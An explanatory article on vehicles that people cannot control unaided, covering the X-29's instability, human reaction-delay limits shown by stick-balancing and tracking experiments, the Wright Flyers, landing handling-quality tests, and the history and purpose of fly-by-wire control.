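# Aircraft and ships that people cannot control unaided, and the case for automatic control

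## What does it mean for a vehicle to be beyond unaided human control?

Unaided control means that a person moves an aircraft's control surfaces or a ship's rudder directly, with no computer correcting the motion, though hydraulic or electric power may supply the force. A vehicle is beyond unaided control when a trained person cannot keep it safely on its intended path without such correction. Some aircraft are designed this way because an unstable shape can be lighter and more agile. It is less clear whether any ship is beyond unaided control, and the argument for ships is mostly about size.

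The two cases look very different. The X-29A was an American research aircraft, similar to a small fighter, with forward-swept wings. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that an uncorrected disturbance would double in 140 milliseconds at the speed and height where the air pressed hardest on the airframe. The COSCO Shipping Aries is a container ship 400 metres long. *Manoeuvring characteristics* (Eloot, Delefortrie and Mostaert, 2018) reports that in trials, with the rudder over, the ship took 136 seconds to turn 90 degrees to port, 148 seconds to starboard, and about 13 minutes to turn a full circle.

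Even with those times, the ship met the manoeuvring criteria of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. A vehicle can be slow to respond without being unstable, or the reverse.

### Stability, the unstable pole and time to double

A hanging pendulum is stable. If it is pushed aside, gravity pulls it back, and it swings until friction brings it to rest. An upturned pendulum, such as a stick balanced on the palm with a weight on top, is unstable. When it leans, gravity pulls it further from the vertical, and the pull grows as it leans more.

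When the lean is small, gravity accelerates the upturned weight away from the vertical in proportion to the lean. The lean therefore grows exponentially, as e^(pt), where t is time and p is the growth rate in radians per second. Engineers call p the unstable pole. For a weight at height L above the hand, p is the square root of g/L, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the lean doubles every 0.693/p seconds. A weight one metre up has a pole of 3.1 radians per second and doubles its lean in 0.22 seconds. At a quarter of a metre, the pole is 6.3 and the lean doubles in 0.11 seconds, so a short stick is harder to balance than a long one.

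An aircraft can behave much like a balanced stick. When a gust lifts the nose, the wing meets the air at a steeper angle and produces more lift. If that extra lift acts behind the centre of gravity, it pushes the nose back down. If it acts ahead of the centre of gravity, it pushes the nose up further, which adds still more lift. An aircraft with this second arrangement is statically unstable. Stein (2003), a control engineer whose company, Honeywell, supplied the X-29's control hardware, pointed out that the equations for such an aircraft closely resemble those for the stick.

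Designers express the offset as a static margin, which is a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width and is negative for an unstable aircraft. Gera gave margins of minus 5 and minus 8 per cent for two earlier unstable test aircraft, and nearly minus 40 per cent for the X-29A.

The doubling time of 140 milliseconds corresponds to a pole of about 5 radians per second. Suppose a gust raises the nose by one degree and nobody, and no computer, moves a surface. The error is two degrees after 0.14 seconds, four after 0.28 and eight after 0.42. (The formula holds only for small disturbances, so it cannot follow the motion much further.)

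An aircraft's unstable pole varies with flight conditions. Grauer (2025), *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, used detailed models of the X-29 in which the pole was 1.5 radians per second at landing-approach speed and 5.1 to 5.2 at nine-tenths of the speed of sound at 8,000 feet. The doubling time falls from nearly half a second in the first case to about an eighth of a second in the second. Stein quoted a pole as high as 6 for some flight conditions. A claim that an aircraft is too unstable to fly by hand therefore needs to specify the speed, height and loading.

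### Feedback, and why delay matters

Feedback keeps an unstable vehicle upright. A human or automatic controller measures the vehicle's motion, compares it with the desired motion to work out a correction, and applies that correction. The vehicle responds, and the process repeats with the new motion. A person does this with the eyes and inner ear, the brain, and the muscles. An automatic system uses gyroscopes and other sensors, a computer, and actuators that move the control surfaces.

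Every such loop has a delay, during which an unstable vehicle keeps diverging, so each correction is based on an error that has since grown. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, took 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay for balancing by eye. In that time, a disturbance to a vehicle with an unstable pole of 5 per second grows by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. For the one-metre stick, the factor is about 2.6.

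A theorem shows that any loop that stabilises the stick must amplify sensing errors, at some frequency, by at least the same factor, e to the power of the pole times the delay. Skill cannot lower this minimum, and a better control program can do so only by shortening the delay. As the task gets harder, the amplification tends to appear as wider swings of the stick, which explains the wobbling. Leong and Doyle call their model, in which the stick can fall only forwards or backwards, "grossly oversimplified", so its numbers indicate the trend but don't measure what people can do.

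Most of the delay in human control comes from seeing and thinking rather than from moving the muscles. When a person shakes a hand in front of a still head, the hand blurs, but when the hand is still and the head shakes at the same rate, the hand stays much sharper. The same eye muscles move the eyes both times, but a fast reflex from the inner ear drives them when the head moves, while following a moving hand relies on slower vision. A person's limits in control therefore depend on which senses the task uses, as well as on how quickly the hands can move.

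### Three limits of a human operator

Pilots cannot control the X-29 unaided because they react too slowly. Their delay is long compared with the time in which a deviation doubles, so a correction no longer fits the aircraft's motion by the time it takes effect. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds matters little on a ship that takes more than two minutes to turn 90 degrees.

The person giving a ship's steering orders must predict where the hull will be several minutes later, after rudder, wind and current have acted on it. On 22 August 2016 the 399-metre container ship CMA CGM Vasco de Gama approached Southampton at night with two marine pilots aboard, local experts who direct ships in port waters. According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the ultra-large container vessel* (2017), the lead pilot ordered 10 degrees of starboard rudder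 at 00:26 and full rudder twenty seconds later. The rate of turn rose to 31 degrees a minute and then dropped. At 00:32 the ship ran aground on the western side of the channel.

The investigators attributed the grounding to starting the turn too far north of the intended track, which left too little room in that wind and tide. Faster steering would not have changed where the turn began. But the case is weak evidence that the task exceeded human ability, because the investigators found that the crew and the marine pilots had the experience, knowledge and resources to do it. They criticised the lack of a detailed plan, unclear roles on the bridge and some over-confidence.

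A person may also fail because they lack the necessary information. For instance, a ship's compass heading does not change when a current carries the whole ship sideways. Stick balancing shows how severe this limit can be. Leong and Doyle found that looking at a low point on the stick, with a cap blocking the view of the rest, makes balancing harder than using a much shorter stick and watching its tip. By their formula, the floor on amplified error is about 2.6 when the weight is one metre up and the eyes are level with it. Halving the height of the weight raises the floor to about 3.8, while keeping the full height but looking only at the halfway point raises it to about 15.

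These limits call for different remedies. Only a faster control loop helps when a vehicle diverges rapidly. For a sluggish ship, a display of the predicted track might be enough, and for an operator who lacks the necessary view, a better sensor or viewpoint might be enough. A person would still steer in both of these cases.

### The layers of automation

"Automatic control" covers several kinds of equipment that do different jobs.

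| Layer | What the equipment does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Powered actuators | Supply the force that moves a surface or rudder | All the sensing, deciding and steering |
| Stability augmentation | Damps or stabilises the motion by feedback | Steers |
| Fly-by-wire | Sends the pilot's inputs as electrical signals to computers that move the surfaces | Steers, through the computers |
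| Autopilot | Holds or follows a chosen heading, height or track | Chooses the heading, height or track |
| Decision support | Displays, predicts or warns | Decides and acts |
| Autonomy | Chooses a manoeuvre or route and carries it out | Sets the goal, and perhaps supervises |

A vehicle can have almost any combination of these, and an Airbus airliner has several in layers. Airbus (2022) defines fly-by-wire as control in which computers process the inputs "made by the pilot or autopilot" and send electrical signals to the actuators. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes five to seven flight-control computers and two separate autopilot computers. When the autopilot is on, its computers supply the inputs that would otherwise come from the pilot's sidestick, and the flight-control computers still move the surfaces.

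A fly-by-wire aircraft need not have an unstable airframe. The Airbus A320, the airliner that brought digital fly-by-wire to all the main control surfaces, is not statically unstable, as Stein noted. Its makers chose the system for other reasons, including lower weight and the ability to keep pilots within the safe range of speeds and angles. Traverse and colleagues describe a fallback called direct mode, for use when the aircraft has lost the sensor units that measure its motion through the air. In that mode it handles much like a conventional aircraft. A pilot could not use such a mode if the airframe diverged in a fraction of a second. An unstable aircraft also does not always need a computer, since the Wright brothers flew theirs by hand.

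A stable aircraft can also depend on its computers. Engineers call a system flight-critical when its loss means the loss of the aircraft. The computers that stabilise a violently unstable aircraft are flight-critical whenever they are needed to hold it steady. Stein judged that even the stable A320 could suffer a catastrophe if its control functions failed completely just before touchdown in an automatic landing, although in cruise the crew could still land it with a limited mechanical back-up.

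The US rule for helicopters and other rotorcraft, eCFR's *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. That makes sense because the pilot can hold the course instead. Overpowering a stabiliser on an aircraft like the X-29, however, would remove the only thing keeping it in the air. The US aviation regulator has a separate rule for such systems on airliners, the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022). If an airliner needs one of these systems to meet the requirements for its flight characteristics, it must have a failure warning that the pilot will notice without having to watch for it.

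Decision support operates outside the control loop. The marine pilots on the Vasco de Gama had a portable unit with its own position sensors and electronic chart. Its screen showed the rate of turn falling, but the unit did not move the rudder. At the far end of the range, *The Past Shapes the Future* (Traverse, 2026) sketches possible roles for artificial intelligence in the cockpit. An "advisor" would handle messages and search documents, a "virtual co-pilot" would detect that the crew was incapacitated and land the aircraft, and a "savior" would invent a solution in an emergency. These roles all concern what the aircraft should do next, and none is needed to stop the nose from diverging.

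### From "too unstable" or "too large" to "must be automated"

A vehicle is too unstable for a person to control when its deviations grow too quickly for the person's delay in responding. Any such claim should therefore give the growth rate, set by the vehicle's unstable pole in a stated flight condition, and the delay of an operator with stated training. It should also specify the task, since holding the nose roughly level for ten seconds is easier than landing in gusts. Stein likened flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, and wrote that a pilot should not be expected to do it without automatic help, "at least for very long".

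Calling a ship "too large" to control is vague. It may mean that the ship leaves a straight course by itself, that it responds late to the rudder, or that nobody on the bridge can tell accurately where it is going. Only the first is an instability. For the other two, we have to ask whether tugs, a wider channel, a wind limit or better training would be enough.

The case for automatic control also depends on whether a machine would do better with the same vehicle, since computers, sensors and actuators have delays and limits too. The X-29's designers discovered late in the work that the aircraft was almost too unstable for the hardware they had. On a ship, a computer can give rudder orders earlier or more accurately, but it cannot make the rudder push harder. If a machine would help, it is also necessary to ask how much of the control it needs to take over, because a fast control loop that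 steadies an aircraft's nose does not have to choose the destination.

Designers choose static instability, usually to reduce drag or weight or to allow quicker manoeuvres. They could instead choose a stable airframe and accept more drag, more weight or slower manoeuvres, so automation is necessary only if we want the unstable shape. If a course-keeping autopilot fails in open water, a navigator has time to take over. A pilot does not have time when errors double every 0.14 seconds, so a working back-up has to be in place before the automation fails.

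## How fast an instability can a person control?

In a laboratory, people can control something whose errors double in less than a fifth of a second. Pilots landing an aircraft need the errors to grow much more slowly. In one set of flight tests, pilots gave the worst possible score to an aircraft whose errors doubled in two seconds, and the engineers of Boeing's supersonic airliner wanted a doubling time of at least six seconds. The laboratory figure depends mainly on the delay in human reactions, while the landing figures also depend on the weather, the pilot's other tasks, how the aircraft responds to the stick, and what failure rate is acceptable.

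### How a person and a vehicle behave together

Duane McRuer, an American control engineer, proposed a simple description of a person in a control loop, the crossover model. It applies when the person sees only an error, such as a pointer's distance from the centre of a dial, and tries to hold it at zero. People handle different vehicles differently, but in McRuer's model they adapt so that person and vehicle together behave in much the same way each time. Jackson, in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, describes the combination as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. In other words, the vehicle moves back towards its target at a speed proportional to the error that the person saw a moment earlier. In engineers' notation:

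Y_p(s) · Y_c(s) = ω_c · e^(−τs) / s

Here Y_p stands for the person, Y_c for the vehicle, τ for the person's effective delay and 1/s for the integration. The crossover frequency, ω_c, measures how hard the person corrects. If ω_c is 3 per second, a one-degree error makes the vehicle move back at three degrees per second after the delay. The loop can follow changes slower than ω_c but mostly fails to follow faster ones.

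The delay in a person's response limits how strongly they can correct an error. A loop of this form is stable only while ω_c times τ is less than π/2, so with a delay of 0.2 seconds, ω_c has to stay below about 7.9 radians per second. Above that limit, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next error, and the swings grow.

To make the combination behave this way, the person has to make up for whatever the vehicle lacks. If holding the stick over gives a steady speed, the person only needs to push in proportion to the error. If it gives a steady acceleration, they must also respond to how fast the error is changing, and start easing off before the error has gone. Engineers call this anticipation "lead". In *Flight Handling Qualities of the Wright Brothers 1905 Flyer III*, Lawrence and Padfield used a pilot model that included both responses and a delay of about 0.2 seconds. They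 note that the more lead an aircraft requires, the harder the pilot generally has to work.

### The limit set by delay

Take the simplest unstable vehicle, whose error x grows at a rate proportional to itself. A person sees the error after a delay d and pushes back in proportion to it, with strength k. The error then changes at the rate

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

The correction must outweigh the error's growth, so k must be greater than p, the unstable pole. Any such k would work if there were no delay, but a delay also sets an upper limit on k, because a strong correction that arrives late pushes the error past zero.

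At the upper limit, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. If we put a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation, the two sides balance only when

p = k·cos(ωd) and ω = k·sin(ωd)

Dividing the second condition by the first gives tan(ωd)/(ωd) = 1/(pd). For the slowest such swing, ωd lies between 0 and π/2, where tan(ωd) is larger than ωd. The left-hand side is therefore greater than 1, so a solution exists only if pd is less than 1. As pd approaches 1, the upper limit on k falls to the lower limit, and once pd reaches 1, no strength of correction works.

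With a delay of 0.2 seconds, p must be below 5 radians per second, so errors must take longer than 0.14 seconds to double. With a delay of 0.15 seconds, p must be below 6.7 and the doubling time longer than 0.10 seconds. The X-29's pole at high speed is a little over 5, just above the first limit and below the second.

Control becomes delicate well before the limit. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a pole of 3, any k between 3 and about 6 keeps the error from growing. With the same delay and a pole of 4.5, k has to lie between 4.5 and about 5.25, so someone whose corrections vary by 10% either way will lose control.

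The bound assumes that the person responds only to the size of the error. People can also respond to how fast the error is changing, or predict where it is going, and real vehicles rarely diverge as simply as the bound assumes. The figure of 1 is therefore a rough guide to the limit, which varies with the vehicle and with how the person corrects the error.

### Laboratory tests of the limit

In 1966 Jex, McDonnell and Phatak described the critical tracking task, an experiment that takes a person to this limit. The operator watches an error on a display and uses a small stick to hold it at zero, while the equipment simulates the simple divergence in the equation above. The pole starts low and rises until the error runs off the display. The operator's score is the value of the pole at that moment.

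Practised operators typically score about 4 to 7 radians per second, or doubling times of about 0.17 to 0.10 seconds. If they corrected only in proportion to the error, a score of 4 would require a delay of no more than 0.25 seconds, and a score of 7 no more than 0.14 seconds. Those are plausible human delays, so the simple bound seems roughly right for this task.

Anyone can test how fast an instability they can control by balancing a stick. In the square-root formula for a balanced weight, a pole of 6 corresponds to a weight 27 centimetres above the hand. A stick of even thickness behaves like a weight two thirds of the way up, so one with a pole of 6 is about 41 centimetres long.

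*Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019) gives the theoretical length of the shortest plain stick that a person can balance by responding to both its lean and how fast the lean is changing. This length is three quarters of g times the square of the delay, or 29 centimetres for a delay of 0.2 seconds and 66 centimetres for 0.3 seconds. Equivalently, the pole p times the delay must be less than the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The stick obeys a different equation from the simple divergence and the person corrects differently, but the product of pole and delay still sets the limit.

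Kovacs and colleagues tested this by having 27 novices balance a stick on a screen with a computer mouse. The experimenters measured each person's delay by making the stick vanish for half a second and timing the first correction after it came back. The delay averaged 0.27 seconds, slightly longer than the 0.23 seconds the same people took to press a button when a light flashed. The mouse, software and screen added another 0.12 seconds.

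After each person had practiced for ten minutes, the experimenters looked for the shortest stick that the person could keep within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds. One success in five tries was enough. They then delayed the computer's response by 0.05 seconds and searched again, repeating this until the added delay reached 0.3 seconds.

The length of the shortest stick a person could balance was roughly proportional to the square of the total delay, as the theory predicts, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27 people. Doubling the delay makes that stick four times as long and halves its unstable pole.

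Nobody balanced a stick as short as the theoretical minimum, which was about 1.1 metres for the average total delay before the experimenters increased it. Balancing a stick that short would require judging every correction perfectly. A 10 per cent error in the strength of the response to the lean more than doubles the minimum length. From the lengths of the sticks that people balanced, Kovacs and colleagues estimated that their subjects' errors in responding to the lean averaged at most 14 per cent. If the errors lay entirely in the response to the rate of lean, the figure would be 40 per cent. The subjects had practised for less than a day, and experts might do better.

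Experiments with real sticks avoid the computer's delay. In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023), 31 people balanced a 90-centimetre stick hinged to a small cart, which they slid along a rail by hand. Twenty-five of them had only one day's experience. The stick could fall only to the left or right. The paper's equations give it a pole of about 4.1 radians per second, so the lean doubles in 0.17 seconds.

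The other six had practised for many days. To find out what the practice had changed, Nagy and colleagues compared recordings of both groups with simulations. A model that used only old information fitted better than one that predicted the stick's current position. In principle, the brain could make this prediction from where the stick was 0.23 seconds ago, because it knows what movements it has just ordered. A perfect prediction would remove the delay from the loop, and the limits above would no longer apply. The practised group noticed slower movements of the stick than the other group did, and put less effort into keeping the cart in place.

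An earlier study that Nagy and colleagues cite found that experts did use prediction when balancing a stick on a fingertip. In that task the stick can also fall towards or away from the face, and people judge its lean poorly in those directions. Prediction may therefore matter most when the senses supply too little information. In either case prediction is never perfect, so a person's delay remains a practical limit, even though clever control could in theory overcome it.

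### The Wright brothers' aircraft

The first powered aeroplane was unstable, and its makers flew it without knowing how unstable it was. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, explains that nearly everyone else trying to build an aircraft wanted one that was stable by itself, while Wilbur and Orville Wright concentrated on giving the pilot control. Neither the Wrights nor the others wrote down equations for an aircraft's rotation. The brothers put the small horizontal surface that controls pitch, the canard, in front of the wings, but could not calculate how it affected stability.

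Lawrence and Padfield later did those calculations, using wind-tunnel measurements and computer models. They found that a pitch disturbance would double in 0.41 seconds on the 1903 Flyer and in 2.19 seconds on the final form of the 1905 Flyer.

The 1905 aircraft was more statically unstable than the 1903 Flyer, with a static margin of about minus 29 per cent compared with minus 24 per cent. But it diverged more slowly because its canard was larger and further forward, and so resisted rotation more strongly. Lawrence and Padfield estimate that this resistance, called pitch damping, was about 1.7 times as strong in the 1905 aircraft, after allowing for size and speed. The larger canard also gave the pilot more power to move the nose.

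The 1903 Flyer was harder to control than the simple bound suggests. Its pole was 1.7 radians per second, so with a delay of 0.2 seconds the product is only 0.34, and control should have been easy. But the bound leaves out the aircraft's other motions. The powered Flyers also tended to pitch slowly up and down, which the Wrights called undulating, and a pilot's late corrections could amplify that motion. Lawrence and Padfield modelled a pilot with a delay of 0.2 seconds who corrected both aircraft equally hard. The corrections stopped the divergence in both cases, but in the 1903 Flyer they made the undulation grow. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, because neither the pilot nor the aircraft would produce it alone. A pilot could prevent it by anticipating the motion, but this took more work.

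The Wrights improved their aircraft by trial and error. In 1904 they tried to cure the undulation by moving the centre of gravity three inches back, but this made the undulation worse. They then put 70 pounds of ballast at the front. In July 1905, after an aircraft had undulated, dived and hit the ground, they rebuilt it with the larger canard. On 5 October they flew 38 kilometres in 38 minutes, stopping only because the fuel ran out.

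Two modern test pilots flew both designs in a simulator at the University of Liverpool and scored them on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an uncontrollable aircraft. The 1903 Flyer got scores worse than 8 for take-off and for steep turns. During take-off its nose kept pitching up and down despite constant, rapid movements of the stick, and a minute after leaving the ground it had climbed only 25 to 30 feet.

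The 1905 Flyer scored better on almost every task. Gentle turns scored 4 to 6 and steeper ones 7 to 9. Climbing and cruising never scored better than 4, because the pilots could not take their attention off the nose for long. The exact scores mean little, because they come from only two pilots, who used modern controls instead of the Wrights' hip cradle. The difference between the aircraft is easier to trust, since it agrees with both the calculations and the Wrights' diaries.

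The 1903 flights show that a skilled pilot can cope with a doubling time of around 0.4 seconds on a short, straight flight. They did not test whether it would be safe to do so routinely, with passengers, in bad weather.

### What pilots need for a safe landing

Kovacs and colleagues counted a person as able to balance a stick of a given length if one try in five lasted 20 seconds. An airliner's crew has to land successfully every time. They also have to follow the glide path, hold their speed and judge the last few feet above the runway, while someone balancing a stick has only that one task. So we should expect the safe doubling time to be much longer than the shortest one anybody can manage.

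Engineers faced the question when they began to design transport aircraft, such as Boeing's supersonic transport, which never flew, that would be unstable if their stabilising systems failed. Schuler and Dahl (1982), in *Proposed Revisions to MIL-F-8785C Related to Flight Safety of Augmented Aircraft*, reviewed the evidence for the US Air Force, which wanted to update its handling rules for military aircraft. They report that a Boeing engineer named Kehrer collected pilots' ratings from simulators and specially equipped aircraft, and took 6.5 as the worst safe rating. To leave a comfortable margin, he required a doubling time of more than six seconds.

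A later study by Sudderth and colleagues found nearly the same figure. Their pilots flew a model of the Boeing aircraft in a large moving simulator at NASA's Ames centre. They approached the runway on instruments at 144 knots, first saw it from a height of 200 feet, and landed. The acceptable doubling time was 5.6 seconds in the turbulence that Boeing had chosen for the design, with vertical gusts of about 1.2 metres per second (root mean square), and it was longer in rougher air.

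In a few of these runs, the stabilising system failed suddenly and without warning. The pilots had no particular trouble with the change, and they rated these runs the same as or better than runs in which the aircraft was unstable from the start. When an error takes several seconds to double, a pilot has time to notice the failure and adjust.

Ground simulators cannot reproduce everything about a landing, so researchers also used variable-stability aircraft. These are ordinary aircraft with added equipment that makes them respond like another design. If a test goes wrong, the crew can return the aircraft to its normal response. Schuler and Dahl examined three sets of these tests in detail.

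Smith used a T-33, a small jet trainer, and had his pilots continue to touchdown unless that became unsafe. Three of the versions he tested were unstable, with doubling times of two, four and six seconds. All three scored about 6 or better, which is poor handling but on the safe side of Kehrer's line.

Wasserman and Mitchell used a larger aircraft to imitate one based on the supersonic airliner Concorde. They tested doubling times of two, four, eight and 60 seconds, in approaches with a crosswind and moderate turbulence. Two versions that doubled in two seconds scored 10. Several others, close to neutral stability, scored 9 or better overall, but two of them scored 10 for the final moments before touchdown. The touchdowns were simulated, with the real wheels still many feet above the ground, and Schuler and Dahl thought this might have affected how precisely the pilots flew.

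Bull's earlier tests, in a B-26 twin-engined bomber, covered the widest range of unstable designs. The pilots followed a beam of light from a mirror landing aid, which demanded precise flying, and usually broke off the landing a few feet above the ground. They rated each version only as acceptable, acceptable but poor, or unacceptable, so their judgements are hard to compare with the numerical scores. Bull found that landing was harder than cruising. He drew separate limits for smooth and rough air, but could not define them by the doubling time alone.

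### Why the doubling time is not enough

Smith's pilots could land an aircraft whose errors doubled every two seconds, but Wasserman and Mitchell's pilots rated aircraft with the same doubling time as uncontrollable. This difference suggests that a pilot's ability to control an unstable aircraft depends on more than its doubling time.

The explanation is that the doubling time describes only part of how an unstable aircraft's nose responds to the stick. The pitching motion has two main parts, one that grows and one that dies away, and the doubling time describes only the first. The second affects how promptly the nose settles into the motion the pilot has asked for. In the T-33 with the two-second doubling time, this second part died away at a rate of about 2.5 per second, so most of it was gone after 0.4 seconds. At 0.6 per second, about the lowest rate that Schuler and Dahl thought acceptable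 from the flight data, the same decay takes 1.7 seconds. The slower decay has much the same effect as adding to the pilot's own delay, because the pilot has to wait to see what a correction has done or else anticipate it.

When Schuler and Dahl plotted the three sets of flight tests together, the scores varied widely among aircraft with the same doubling time and improved as the damping increased. The Wright Flyers fit this pattern, because the 1905 aircraft's stronger damping made it easier to fly. The T-33 and the imitation Concorde also differed in control sensitivity. An inch of stick movement turned the T-33's nose about 24 times as strongly, and Schuler and Dahl considered the imitation Concorde's controls too insensitive for its results to apply widely.

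The 5.6-second figure has the same problem. Sudderth and colleagues changed the doubling time by adjusting how strongly an automatic system resisted pitching, which also changed the damping. The change in damping may partly explain why the pilots' scores got worse, so the figure may not apply to a different aircraft.

Schuler and Dahl then separated the effects in a ground simulator with three pilots. They set the doubling time at two, four or six seconds and, for each value, varied how quickly the other part of the motion died away. They concluded that a criterion based only on doubling time was invalid and proposed tentative limits that combined the two rates, with corrections for how the nose responded to the controls and how sensitive the stick was.

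Schuler and Dahl's work on the F-111A, a swing-wing strike aircraft, suggests another reason for caution. With the centre of gravity 45.3 per cent of the way back along the wing's reference width, the doubling time was six seconds. Moving the centre of gravity back by 1.2 percentage points cut that to four seconds, and another 4 points cut it to two. Moving it forward by 1.3 points from the six-second position made the aircraft slightly stable. When a divergence is this slow, a small change in loading greatly alters the doubling time, and Schuler and Dahl suspected that pilots would hardly notice the difference.

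The six-second rule is best understood as a cautious choice for one airliner rather than the limit of human control, since the T-33 pilots managed with two seconds. But the landing tests all involved much slower instabilities than people can control in the laboratory. An aircraft whose errors double in 0.14 seconds diverges about 14 times as fast as the worst cases these pilots tried to land.

| Vehicle or test | Doubling time (seconds) | Outcome | Source |
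|---|---|---|---|
| Simple divergence, delay of 0.15 seconds | 0.10 | Theoretical limit for proportional correction | Calculation above |
| Simple divergence, delay of 0.2 seconds | 0.14 | Theoretical limit for proportional correction | Calculation above |
| Critical tracking task | About 0.10 to 0.17 | Practised operators lose control | Jex, McDonnell and Phatak |
| 90-centimetre stick on a rail | 0.17 | People balance it, most with one day's experience | Nagy and colleagues |
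| 1903 Wright Flyer | 0.41 | Short, straight flights; simulator scores worse than 8 for take-off and steep turns | Lawrence and Padfield |
| 1905 Wright Flyer | 2.19 | A flight of 38 kilometres; simulator scores of 4 to 6 for gentle turns | Lawrence and Padfield |
| Concorde-based aircraft, landing approach | 2 | Score of 10, uncontrollable | Schuler and Dahl |
| T-33, landing | 2, 4 and 6 | Scores of about 6 or better | Schuler and Dahl |
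| Boeing supersonic transport, simulated landing in turbulence | 5.6 | Shortest acceptable time | Schuler and Dahl |
| Boeing supersonic transport, design rule | 6 | Shortest permitted time, with a safety margin | Schuler and Dahl |

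## Which aircraft cannot be flown without a computer, and why were they built that way?

The clearest public example is the X-29, whose pitch errors would double in as little as 0.12 seconds without computer correction. Several combat aircraft are also unstable, but few reliable figures on them are public. Airliners such as the A320 are stable, and their makers chose computers for other reasons. Designers accept an unstable airframe because it can reduce drag and weight and help the nose respond faster.

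### What an unstable airframe saves

On a conventional stable aircraft, the centre of gravity lies ahead of the wing's centre of lift, so the lift tends to tip the nose down and the tail has to push down to keep the aircraft level. Stein points out that this push offsets some of the wing's lift, and that the aircraft must also carry the tail's weight.

Suppose an aircraft weighs ten tonnes, the wing's lift acts 0.3 metres behind the centre of gravity, and the tail is six metres behind the centre of gravity. To balance the aircraft, the tail has to push down with a twentieth of the wing's lift, so the wing has to lift about 10.5 tonnes to support both the weight and that push. If the designer puts the centre of gravity 0.3 metres behind the wing's lift instead, the tail balances the aircraft by pushing up, and the wing has to lift only 9.5 tonnes. The drag from producing lift grows roughly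 with the square of the lift, so the wing's drag from lift falls by nearly a fifth, although the tail's own lift adds a little drag back.

With less to lift, the wing and tail can also be smaller. Tomayko (2000), in *Computers Take Flight*, a history of NASA's early work on digital flight control, reports a Boeing study of the KC-135, a large tanker aircraft. Boeing estimated that making it less stable would cut the airframe's weight by 25 per cent with no loss of payload. This saving was calculated on paper and shows only what designers hoped to achieve.

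Instability can also make the nose respond faster. To raise the nose of a stable aircraft, the tail has to overcome a restoring force, whereas in an unstable aircraft the wing's extra lift helps raise it. Johnsen (2013) quotes the X-29 pilot Theodore Wierzbanowski in *Sweeping Forward*, a history of the aircraft. When Wierzbanowski pulled the stick, the computer first let the aircraft diverge in the direction he wanted, then moved the control surfaces the other way to stop the nose where he had asked.

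Instability makes an aircraft more agile only up to a point, because the control surfaces also have to stop the rotation, which takes more force in a more unstable aircraft. Fred Webster, a flight-test engineer on the X-29, told Johnsen that a little instability helps, as in the F-16 fighter, but that many people wrongly think a lot helps more. The X-29 could not turn as hard as the F-15 or F-16. Engineers had tested its structure only up to its design load, and pilots could not exceed 80 per cent of that load.

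### Why the instability is worse below the speed of sound

The centre of lift moves backwards when an aircraft goes supersonic. In simple theory, it is a quarter of the way back from the front edge of a thin, flat wing at subsonic speed and halfway back at supersonic speed.

If the centre of gravity of such a wing is 48 per cent of the way back, the wing is slightly stable at supersonic speed, with a margin of 2 per cent. When it slows to subsonic speed, the centre of lift moves forward and the margin becomes minus 23 per cent. Moving the centre of gravity forward to 20 per cent would give a stable margin of 5 per cent at subsonic speed. But the margin at supersonic speed would be 30 per cent, and the tail would have to push down hard, causing a lot of drag. Concorde avoided this choice by pumping fuel backwards and forwards to move its centre of gravity.

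The X-29's designers accepted severe instability below the speed of sound to get low drag near and above it. Rogers Smith and Kurt Schroeder, two of its test pilots, gave its subsonic static margin as minus 35 per cent and described the aircraft as neutral to slightly stable at supersonic speed. Stein also reported the large instability at subsonic speed, but wrote that the aircraft was still slightly unstable at supersonic speed.

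These percentages do not show how fast an aircraft diverges. If we ignore damping, the unstable pole is roughly

p = √(q·S·c·a·h / I)

Here S is the wing's area, c is its average width from front to back, and a is the rate at which lift increases as the nose rises. The fraction h is the size of the negative margin, I is the aircraft's resistance to rotation in pitch, and q is half the air's density times the square of the speed. The pole therefore rises in proportion to speed, but only with the square root of the margin.

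That helps explain why the slow 1905 Wright Flyer, with a margin not far from the X-29's, diverged much more gradually. Christian Gelzer, a NASA historian, told CNN that the F-18 fighter was 5 per cent unstable and the X-29 was 35 per cent unstable. According to the formula, if the two were otherwise alike and flew at the same speed, the X-29 would diverge about 2.6 times as fast, although its instability figure is seven times as large.

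### From the F-8 to current fighters

Engineers used electrical flight controls before they had suitable digital computers. The Avro Arrow, a Canadian interceptor that first flew in 1958, was unstable in yaw, the side-to-side motion of the nose. According to Tomayko, a much larger fin would have corrected this, but Avro's designers used analogue electronic circuits to steady the aircraft instead.

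NASA made the first flight with a digital system on 25 May 1972. Its engineers had connected the pilot's controls in an F-8 fighter built in 1958 to a computer of the type that guided the Apollo lunar lander, with analogue circuits as a back-up. The pilot, Gary Krier, had spent more than 200 hours in a ground simulator that copied the aircraft's hardware and software. He took off towards a dry lakebed, where he could land straight ahead if the controls malfunctioned.

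The F-8's flights showed that a pilot could trust a digital computer to move the control surfaces. Because the F-8 had a conventional airframe, the flights did not test whether a computer could hold a highly unstable aircraft steady.

General Dynamics deliberately made the YF-16, a prototype that first flew in 1974, slightly unstable at subsonic speed, and did the same with the F-16 that followed. Both had analogue computers, whereas the F-8's system was digital. NASA did use the F-8 to test the kind of sidestick that General Dynamics planned for the F-16. Digital computers soon replaced analogue ones, partly because engineers could change how an aircraft responded by rewriting software. Tomayko writes that within ten years of Krier's flight, designers of military aircraft were using only digital computers, though he credits other research programmes as well as NASA's.

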